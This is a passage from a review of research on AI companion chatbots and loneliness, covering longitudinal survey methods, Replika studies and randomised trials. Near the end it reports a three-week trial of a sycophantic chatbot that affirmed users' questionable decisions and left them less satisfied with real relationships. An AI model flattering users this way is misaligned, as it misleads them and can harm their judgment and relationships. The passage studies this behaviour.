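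Much of the disagreement may come from researchers using different cut-offs. *A longitudinal study of the individual‐ and group‐level problematic gaming* (Vadlin, Åslund and Nilsson, 2018) used the first two surveys of the Swedish cohort and classed roughly the top quarter of scorers as problematic gamers. Three years later, 46.1% of them still were. *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents* (Geudens, Bradt and colleagues, 2026) used a strict cut-off that fewer than 2% of gamers met in any year. Of the 344 who answered all three annual surveys, 14 met it at least once, three met it twice and nobody met it all three times.

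The underlying scores were about equally stable in Sweden and Flanders, with correlations between surveys of 0.56 and 0.50 to 0.60, even though the Flemish problems look far more transient. If scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.55, about half the people in the top quarter would still be there at the next survey, but only about a fifth of those in the top 2% would still be in the top 2%. A strict cut-off makes problems look brief because a small drop in score can put someone below it.

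### What the five-year Canadian data show

The most optimistic findings come from the Quinte cohort of Canadian adults, who answered questions about gambling and other habits. In *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues (2015) analysed yes-or-no answers about whether over-involvement in activities including exercise, shopping, video games and "Internet chat lines" had caused significant problems in the past 12 months. People using chat lines at the time would have talked mainly to other people.

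Over five annual surveys, 144 people reported a problem with online chatting. Of these, 106 (73.6%) reported it in only one survey, 25 in two, and seven in four or five. People also most often reported a problem only once for every other activity, including video games (76.1%) and shopping (64.2%). Few people sought help, so Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues conclude that most recovered on their own, contrary to the idea that addictions get steadily worse without treatment.

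Some of this recovery may be *regression to the mean*. When researchers select people who report a problem in a particular year, many of them will be having an unusually bad year or giving an unusually negative answer, so the group will on average report less trouble the next time. The severity scores fit this explanation. Among people who reported a chatting problem in the first survey, average severity fell from 3.5 to 1.3 a year later. It fell from 4.2 to 1.0 among those who first reported one in the second survey, and from 3.6 to 0.4 among those who first reported one in the third. Problems that really were short-lived would produce the same pattern. Participants also answered the severity questions only if they reported a problem, so anyone who later reported none apparently counted as having no symptoms.

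The single question makes recovery even harder to distinguish from error. Suppose one person in 200 ticked the box for online chatting in each survey by mistake or because of a passing annoyance. Among 4,121 people, about 100 would report a problem once and about one would report it more than once. The surveys found 106 and 38. Such answers could explain nearly all the one-time reports, but not the repeated ones.

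Reports of chatting problems also fell from 1.5% of the cohort in the first survey to 0.7% in the last. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues suggest that people may have learned that each "yes" led to 21 more questions, or that the survey itself prompted them to change. They note that reports of lifetime gambling addiction didn't fall between the first two surveys, which is some evidence that people weren't becoming more likely to say no in general.

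The Quinte results are good evidence that people who report a problem one year usually don't report it the next. They are much weaker evidence that those people have recovered, because studies with longer questionnaires find that symptom scores are moderately stable even when few people stay above a cut-off. A brief problem can also do lasting damage, for example by ending a marriage.

### Can these models be used on chatbot users yet?

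No study of companion users appears to have fitted a growth curve or growth mixture model to surveys spread over many months. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, describes large-scale and longer-term evidence as "rare but growing", and its example is a trial that lasted several weeks. Zhang and colleagues surveyed their Character.AI users only twice, too few for a growth curve.

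Other studies are too short to chart users' long-term paths. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited 139 people with AI companions and, over four weeks, compared how they responded to their own companion and to a chatbot built for the study. In that time, even the affected tenth of users in the earlier example would have moved by only about 0.1 SD. The four user profiles that Kirk and colleagues identified also come from a four-week trial.

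*From “usefulness” to “dependence”* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest match in design, though it covers academic use of AI rather than companionship. It surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times over 18 months about their use of generative AI, including whether they depended on it for academic work. The analysis compared only the average scores at each survey, but four surveys are enough to fit a separate growth curve for each student. Those curves could show whether a few students became much more dependent than the rest.

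## Does chatbot use lead to loneliness, or loneliness to chatbot use?

A growth curve describes how one score changes over time. It could show that a companion user became lonelier over a year, but not whether the loneliness came before or after the heavy chatbot use. To find out which tends to come first, researchers measure loneliness and chatbot use in every survey and test whether each predicts the other in the next survey.

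### Two equations, one for each direction

The usual method is the *cross-lagged panel model*, which has two equations:

Lᵢ(t) = a₁ × Lᵢ(t − 1) + b₁ × Uᵢ(t − 1) + eᵢ(t)

Uᵢ(t) = a₂ × Uᵢ(t − 1) + b₂ × Lᵢ(t − 1) + fᵢ(t),

where Lᵢ(t) is person i's loneliness at survey t, Uᵢ(t) is their chatbot use, and e and f are the parts that the equations leave unexplained. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ describe how far loneliness and use persist from one survey to the next. The *cross-lagged effects* are b₁ and b₂. To estimate b₁, the model compares people who were equally lonely at the last survey but used chatbots to different degrees. To estimate b₂, it compares people with equal use but different levels of loneliness.

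If b₁ is 0.10 SD, then of two equally lonely people, the one whose chatbot use is 1 SD higher will on average be 0.10 SD lonelier at the next survey. Effects of this kind are usually small. *Reciprocal Within-Person Dynamics Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Physical Activity, and Loneliness* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks of 0.03 for a small effect, 0.07 for medium and 0.12 for large.

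The model can show an effect where none exists. Suppose that Clara is shy, usually scores 3.0 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and talks to a chatbot for ten hours a month. David usually scores 2.0 and talks to one for two hours. Chatbot use doesn't affect how lonely either of them is. In January, Clara has just had a visit from an old friend and David is at home with flu, so both score 2.5. By May, they are back to their usual scores. Because they were equally lonely in January and the heavier user then became lonelier while the lighter user became less lonely, chatbot use appears to have caused the difference.

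The same error can affect a whole sample. Suppose that 60% of the variation in both loneliness and use comes from stable differences between people, that the rest is temporary ups and downs, and that the stable levels have a correlation of 0.5. Loneliness then has a correlation of 0.60 with loneliness at the next survey and 0.30 with use at either survey. The cross-lagged effect comes out as

(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.13

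in both directions, which counts as large by the benchmarks, although neither variable affects the other. Recruiting more people would only make the false effect look more certain.

### Removing each person's usual level

The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* first splits every score into three parts:

Lᵢ(t) = m(t) + Aᵢ + lᵢ(t)

Uᵢ(t) = n(t) + Bᵢ + uᵢ(t).

Here m(t) and n(t) are the averages for everyone at survey t, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are person i's stable distances from those averages (the random intercepts), and lᵢ(t) and uᵢ(t) are the person's departures from their own usual level at that survey. The model then applies the cross-lagged equations to the departures alone:

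lᵢ(t) = a₁ × lᵢ(t − 1) + b₁ × uᵢ(t − 1) + eᵢ(t),

with a matching equation for use. In January, Clara's loneliness was 0.5 points below her usual level, but her chatbot use was normal for her. Her use therefore can't account for her return to 3.0 in May, and the false effect disappears.

This model needs at least three surveys. Two surveys of two variables provide 10 variances and covariances, which are too few to estimate the model's 13 unknown quantities. Three surveys provide 21 for 20 unknown quantities, but the model can still be hard to fit. In *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, a study of older adults, the model produced no usable estimates until the researchers simplified how it handled characteristics that changed over time, such as health.

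Random intercepts account for causes that stay the same, such as shyness, but not causes that change, such as a depression that sets in between two surveys. They can also hide the slow effects that matter most here. If years of companion use had already made someone lonelier before the study began, and their use and loneliness both stayed high throughout, the model would treat the added loneliness as part of that person's stable level. Hu and colleagues accept that their model can't show long-term accumulation. Finding no within-person effect is therefore good evidence against a strong link from one survey to the next, but weaker evidence against a cumulative effect.

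### Two gaming studies with different answers

Hu and colleagues applied the newer model to three surveys, six months apart, of 1,332 gamers at five Chinese middle schools. When pupils were lonelier than usual, they tended to have more symptoms of gaming disorder than usual six months later (0.14, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.17). They also tended to be lonelier than usual at the survey after one in which they had more symptoms than usual (0.18, 0.14 to 0.22). Pupils' stable levels of loneliness and symptoms were correlated at 0.47, so those who were generally lonelier also tended to have more symptoms in general.

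The reinforcing cycle that Hu and colleagues describe is small enough to die out. Suppose that 30% of any departure from a pupil's usual level carries over to the next survey. A pupil who is 1 SD lonelier than usual will, six months later, be 0.30 SD lonelier than usual and have 0.14 SD more gaming symptoms. After a year, the pupil will be about 0.12 SD lonelier than usual, compared with 0.09 SD if gaming had no effect on loneliness. A bad spell would grow by itself only if the carry-over plus the square root of the product of the two cross-lagged effects exceeded 1, and here the sum is 0.46.

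The order of events is also open to doubt. The symptom checklist asks about the past 12 months, but the surveys were six months apart, so a symptom that a pupil reported in the second survey could have ended before the first. The model also assumes that each effect was equally strong in both half-years. The older two-equation model, applied to the correlations in the paper, gives an effect of symptoms on loneliness of only 0.03 in the first half-year and 0.14 in the second.

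Ye, Fong and Yip (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Depressive Symptoms, and Hikikomori Symptoms*, surveyed 1,560 Hong Kong gamers aged 15 to 29 three times over a year. They found no significant within-person effect between gaming symptoms and depression in either direction. However, stable levels of gaming symptoms, depression and hikikomori (prolonged withdrawal from social life) were correlated, at 0.33 to 0.41 among gamers under 25 and 0.53 to 0.64 among older ones. People who played to escape real-world problems tended to have higher levels of all three, which suggests a common cause.

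The older model would probably have shown effects in both directions between gaming symptoms and depression. Applied to the correlations that Ye and colleagues report, its two equations give effects of 0.06 to 0.13. Ye and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found mutual effects because they used this model.

Their null result is uncertain because only 408 people answered the third survey. They also seem too confident in concluding that problematic gaming leads to social withdrawal in younger gamers, since the effect (0.12 to 0.14) was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one measured loneliness in pupils aged about 13 and the other measured depression in people with an average age of 23.

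### A year of surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn tested whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people with an average age of 40 completed at least one survey, 466 completed three and 979 completed all four.

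At each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included regular social conversation, companionship, and advice on life decisions, so some people who reported social use may never have thought of the chatbot as company. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use at each survey, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

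Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the same four months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the following survey. The second measure covered social connection more broadly. People who felt less connected also used chatbots more later, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

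In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use affects people's feelings of isolation more than their stable view of their social lives. This is plausible, because a few months of evening conversations with a chatbot could make someone feel more cut off without changing whether they see themselves as having friends.

The results could also differ for statistical reasons. Of two effects that are nearly the same size, one can be statistically significant and the other not. Answers to a single question also change more over time than scores on a long scale, and if a model doesn't fully remove stable differences between people, those differences bias its estimates more when the measure is more changeable. In the artificial sample above, the false effect of use on loneliness would be 0.08 if 80% of the variation in loneliness were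 stable, but 0.15 if only 50% were.

The researchers also asked about major events, such as moving house, starting a relationship or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to lower social connection four months later, but they didn't lead to more social chatbot use. This makes it less likely that breakups explain the link between social connection and social chatbot use. Slowly worsening depression could still explain it, since it would not appear on a list of events.

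Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction fixed in advance. Using two measures of loneliness raises the chance of at least one false positive for a given direction from 5% to as much as 10%. The link from loneliness to later chatbot use is more convincing because it appeared on both measures.

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese vocational students three times, about eight weeks apart. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness.

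The student study measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how much they used them. A heavy user who found the replies hollow would have scored low, so this study and Folk and Dunn's could both be right. The student study also used the older cross-lagged model, so its results could partly reflect stable differences between students. For instance, cheerful students might find most conversations supportive and also be less lonely.

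### Does time with a chatbot replace time with people?

If companion use makes people lonelier, displacement is an obvious explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested it by asking the 439 Character.AI users who completed their second survey how much time they spent with people in person. With only two surveys, they couldn't use random intercepts. They fitted a path model instead, which in simplified form is

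use₂ = a × use₁ + other terms

well-being₂ = r × well-being₁ + b × use₂ + c × use₁ + other terms,

where the numbers refer to the two surveys. The *direct link* between early use and later well-being is c. The *indirect link* is a × b: people who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and that later use went with lower well-being. A second model added time spent with people in person. The table shows the results in SD.

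| Aspect of chatbot use | Direct link from use at the start | Indirect link through later use | Later use and time with people | Later use and well-being, through time with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

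The indirect links are statistically significant but very small. A fall of 0.03 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile for well-being to about the 49th. The estimated direct links are at least as large but less precise, so the study can't rule out a direct link with early use.

Although the surveys were a year apart, Zhang and colleagues measured time with people, well-being and later chatbot use in the same one, so they can't establish which came first. This weakens the evidence for displacement. Someone who became depressed ten months into the study might have stopped seeing friends, turned to a chatbot and reported lower well-being, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot hadn't displaced any time with friends.

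The researchers also didn't ask at the start how much time participants spent with other people, so they don't know whether it fell. The equation linking chatbot use to time with people doesn't adjust for well-being at the start either. Some of the heavy users may have been unhappy and seen few people all along.

The researchers counted people who had quit using chatbots as having no use, so the results could mainly reflect differences between people who quit and people who continued. But the results were similar among the 331 participants who still used chatbots. The models also corrected for attrition, though no correction can fully make up for losing so many participants.

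They also found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later (0.32), even after adjusting for whether companionship had been their main purpose. Among the 331 continuing users, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. So loneliness may not be the only route into companion use, and some people may start for entertainment and come to value the company. Zhang and colleagues add that if chatbots displace people, users' friends and relatives lose company too. Surveying only the users would not measure that loss.

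### Motives a year before problematic use

Suh and colleagues studied what comes before problematic use. The 114 US adults in their study had taken part in a five-week chatbot experiment in 2024. When it ended, they rated four kinds of motive for using AI: practical goals, entertainment, social contact and escape from problems. A year later, they completed the questionnaire on problematic use.

All four motives in 2024 predicted more problematic use in 2025. For each additional standard deviation of a motive, problematic use was higher by 0.20 points (practical goals) to 0.33 points (social contact) on a scale from 1 to 5. The study was too small to show that one motive matters more than another. With all four in the same model, none was significant by itself.

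Suh and colleagues then tested whether how often people used AI, or what they used it for, helped explain the link between motivation and problematic use. They measured emotional purpose with two statements, about using AI to overcome difficulties and to manage feelings. For overall motivation, emotional purpose accounted for about 60% of the link, compared with 18% for frequency. Even for practical motives, emotional purpose accounted for more of the link than frequency did. The researchers warn that these percentages are unstable in such a small sample.

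The comparison may also favour emotional purpose because the measures overlap. The questionnaire on problematic use includes a statement about using the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. Both measures also come from the same survey, and nobody measured problematic use in 2024, so problematic use may have come before emotional use. Suh and colleagues suggest that risk lies in a drift towards emotional use, but they measured purpose only once, so they couldn't observe any drift.

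Loneliness at the start of the 2024 experiment was almost unrelated to problematic use about 14 months later, with a correlation of 0.03. With 114 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.21. When loneliness and problematic use were measured in the same survey, their correlation was 0.29. This pattern could mean that problematic use makes people lonely, or that a recent change in their lives caused both. Lonely people may also turn to chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found, but without losing control of their use.

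### What Replika users wrote before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, analysed people's existing Reddit posts rather than their answers to a survey. They identified Replika users from phrases such as "my Replika", then compared each person's posts from the year before their first post or comment on a Replika forum with those from the year after.

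They used three comparison groups: people who posted on forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. To make the groups comparable, they used *propensity score matching*. They estimated each person's chance of belonging to the Replika group from their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, then compared people whose chances were similar. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two.

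The researchers then calculated a *difference in differences*:

(Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

If lonely posts rose from 2.0% to 3.0% of all posts among Replika users and from 2.0% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the result would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. This subtraction removes stable differences between the groups and any change that affected both equally. The table shows the actual results for three kinds of language, in percentage points.

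| Posts showing signs of | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistants | Compared with no AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant. For loneliness, they amount to two or three extra posts in every 500. The paper also gives these as relative differences of 63% to 106%, which sound much larger because lonely posts were rare to begin with.

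These results depend on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. That is doubtful, because people often try a companion when something has gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, one of whom had lost his partner and created a character who resembled her. A bereavement could both lead someone to Replika and make their posts sadder, and matching people on their posts from the year before wouldn't account for a loss that happened just before they joined the forum.

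A person's first post may also come long after they started using Replika, so the "before" year can include months of conversations with it. The researchers collected each person's entire Reddit history, so the "after" year would include posts on Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural topic. Some posts may have been reactions to the company's decisions, such as its abrupt removal of erotic role play in early 2023, which distressed many users.

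The interviews can't show how common an experience is, but they show how displacement might work. One woman said that she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human contact first but kept ending up in bed, chatting with Replika. By contrast, a man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out rehearsed one with a character who resembled her, and it helped him get his thoughts in order. Another participant's chatbot advised him to look for more people to talk to, but he had no one.

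Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of the subject, but also reports that the researchers don't consider their findings a definitive answer. The more cautious description fits the evidence better. One of the researchers says in the article that people stop reaching out over time. Some interviews support this, but the Reddit analysis didn't measure how often people contacted their friends.

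### Where the studies agree

There is better evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse. Folk and Dunn found this link on both of their measures, and people Yuan and colleagues interviewed described it from experience. The evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness is more mixed. Replika users came to express more loneliness in their posts, and Folk and Dunn found more isolation after increased use. But Folk and Dunn found no significant change on their broader measure, and the Chinese students who felt supported by chatbots became less lonely. Zhang and colleagues found only tiny links between chatbot use and lower well-being.

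None of these studies can show that chatbot use caused loneliness, because people chose how much to use a chatbot. Random assignment avoids this problem, but the four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* found no significant effects of the chatbot modes and conversation types it compared.

If chatbot use displaces time with people, a user's chatbot hours should rise first, then their time with friends should fall, and then their loneliness should increase. If time with friends falls first, the chatbot is more likely to be filling an existing gap. The most direct way to study displacement without an experiment would be to record hours with chatbots and hours with people at every survey, but no panel here did so.

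## What happens when people are assigned to use a chatbot, or to stop?

Random assignment rules out reverse causation, but a trial's result still depends on what its comparison group does. Suppose a student's loneliness would fall by 3 points after two weeks of talking to a chatbot, by 1 point if the student kept a diary instead, and by 5 points if the student texted another student. The chatbot would then reduce loneliness by 2 points more than the diary but 2 points less than texting another student. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, Tappin argues that the effects measured in chatbot research generally depend on what people would otherwise have done.

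### Relief after a conversation

Interviews with people who use companion apps can't show whether the apps relieve loneliness, because anyone who didn't benefit has probably stopped using them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues therefore ran experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), to their knowledge the first to test the causal effect. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

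The comparison with the task assistant is the most informative of these. Both programs reply promptly and politely, so the companion's advantage probably comes from how it talks to people rather than the novelty of chatting with a machine. The comparison with the stranger is a weaker test, since most lonely people would rather hear from a friend.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told 404 Media that people report feeling better when researchers ask them right after a chatbot conversation. Li's own trial tested a separate question, whether daily conversations make people less lonely in general.

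### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

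Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Those who chatted with Sam, a chatbot, did no better on loneliness than those who kept a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. The chatbot therefore seems to have given them repeated short-term relief without making them less lonely within two weeks.

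Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. Students responded with more empathy to people than to Sam, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can also care for someone else. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the researchers didn't randomise the chance to give support. The human partners were also possible new friends on the same campus, who could invite the students to a study group or a party. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026).

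The comparison also slightly favoured the human group because its pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most students reported little loneliness at the start, which left less room for improvement. That can't fully explain why Sam didn't reduce loneliness, because the students who texted each other did improve. But the results may not apply to very isolated people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot could be more valuable to someone with few, such as an isolated older adult.

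With about 99 students per group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. If we again assume a correlation of 0.8 between starting and final loneliness, an observed difference of zero between Sam's group and the journal group would have had a 95% confidence interval of about −0.17 to +0.17 SD.

A three-week trial of a commercial companion has about the same precision. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The games are a sensible comparison because they also involve language, a screen and a daily routine, but not companionship. The researchers found no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes feeling part of a community. Participants who did the minimum spent three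 and a half hours with Replika in total, so the result is evidence against a large effect of light use.

Guingrich and Graziano then found that participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. Participants rated this impact from harmful to helpful, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the neutral midpoint, so someone who thought Replika had badly damaged a friendship could get the same score as someone who thought it had rescued one. How humanlike Replika seemed to each person also wasn't randomly assigned, so the pattern could reflect a general tendency to react strongly.

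### More emotional use against ordinary use

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. In the encouraged group, perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceived AI empathy by 26. The group also became more comfortable seeking personal help from AI and using it to manage stress.

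This suggests that people can start to feel attached to an ordinary assistant within weeks if they use it for emotional support. *Demand effects* may have inflated the numbers somewhat. These occur when participants guess what a study is about and adjust their behaviour or answers to fit. Someone encouraged for five weeks to confide in a chatbot might feel they ought to report a bond. This is less of a problem for the main outcomes of the trial with word games, because a general loneliness questionnaire doesn't mention chatbots.

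### Two versions of the same trial

The trial by Fang and colleagues is larger, but everyone in it used ChatGPT, so it can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another, but not whether using it is better than not using it. The researchers combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended) to make nine conditions, each with only about 109 people. To compare kinds of conversation, they could pool the modes, which gave them about 327 people in each group.

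The conclusions changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text ones, but that this advantage shrank among heavier users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The revised abstract, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions. Journalists had already covered the first version widely, so the earlier findings still circulate.

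Those earlier findings were weak evidence in any case, because the trial allowed many comparisons. Comparing each of two modes with text, and each of two kinds of conversation with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If none of the conditions had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05.

The revised result is more informative than most null results from chatbot trials. With 327 people in each group and a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would be about ±0.09 SD. Large differences between kinds of conversation are therefore unlikely at this dose. However, the researchers asked for a minimum of only five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3.

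### Why heavy use in a trial isn't randomised

The revised abstract also reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This comparison is not randomised, because the trial randomly assigned people to talk or type but let them choose whether to stop after five minutes or continue for half an hour. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also become lonelier because of the breakup.

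The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. It can't account for a breakup in the second week, and it can't even fully account for loneliness that was there from the beginning, because questionnaires measure it with error. Suppose that nobody's true loneliness changes during the trial, that it has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use because lonely people use the chatbot more, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85. Loneliness scores then have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.277 with use. After adjusting for the starting score, heavier use still appears to increase loneliness by

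(0.277 − 0.85 × 0.277) / (1 − 0.277²) ≈ 0.045 SD

for each extra SD of use. In a sample of 981 people, that false effect would be statistically significant nearly three times out of four.

The same problem affects the earlier claim that the advantage of voice shrank among heavier users. Random assignment made the voice and text groups alike, but not the heavy users within them. If a pleasant voice kept lonely people talking, for instance, heavy voice users would be lonelier than heavy text users even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

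Heavy use may still be harmful. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of chatbot use, such as 5 or 45 minutes a day.

### Whom would people rather talk to?

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study of 981 people and ChatGPT. This is the same trial, so the paper adds a new outcome but not independent confirmation. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

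| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for starting preferences, people in the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end as people in the non-personal group (95% interval 2.1 to 4.4), and about half the odds of choosing a human (0.56, 0.38 to 0.83). People in the open-ended group, who could talk about whatever they liked, also moved towards AI significantly more than the non-personal group, but they did not move away from humans significantly more.

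But the groups already differed before the first conversation. In the personal group, 31.6% would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If chance alone had formed three groups of 327, differences this large would occur less than once in 200 trials. A likely explanation is that the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They excluded people who missed daily tasks, barely used the chatbot or skipped surveys, and some of these exclusions depended on behaviour after assignment. People who disliked confiding in software may have given up on the personal prompts, leaving a group more open to AI. Adjusting for starting preferences corrects part of this, but the remaining participants' preferences may also have shifted towards AI more easily. The same exclusions could have affected Fang and colleagues' results.

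The participants also reported only what they would choose, not whom they actually talked to. Still, the finding matters for slow effects, because people could begin gradually changing whom they confide in long before they feel lonelier.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people first chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then had a five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People rated the AI clearly better than the human only if they had initially chosen the AI. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen an AI, so the difference wasn't due to how the AI treated them.

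Every trial that assigns people to a chatbot will include some people who would never have chosen one, and they may get less out of it than real companion users do. Sam and Replika might therefore have done more for people who wanted them.

### Three weeks with a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial that recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed 1,364. Three groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions, each group with a different chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed their views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned their reasoning. A fourth group had no chatbot and only answered surveys at the beginning and end. The topics often involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting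 sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), but they didn't spend significantly less time with others. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as an equal to friends and family when they wanted advice. The researchers think people became less satisfied because they compared their interactions with others to those with a flattering chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

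In a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The estimate is tentative because the researchers randomised the chatbot's style, not the gap. They tested one rival explanation, that people came away blaming whoever they had quarrelled with, in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not increase blame.

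The satisfaction result compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, relative to using no chatbot. Satisfaction also wasn't one of the trial's primary outcomes. Of those, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility (being willing to accept that one may be wrong) did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial does suggest that relationships can feel less rewarding before people spend less time on them, which a study that recorded only hours with friends would have missed.

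People may also choose a sycophantic chatbot over other styles. In another experiment, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three styles, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In the three-week trial, people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as time went on, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

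### Two weeks without AI

All of these trials gave people a chatbot or changed how they used one. In an *abstention trial*, also called a deactivation experiment, researchers instead recruit people who already use a product and randomly assign some of them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 625 American ChatGPT users, run between May and July 2026. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

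The researchers asked 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and a comparison group of 319 to avoid them for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the comparison group less likely to guess its role or lose interest than if it had given up nothing. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It couldn't detect other assistants used on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants about their use.

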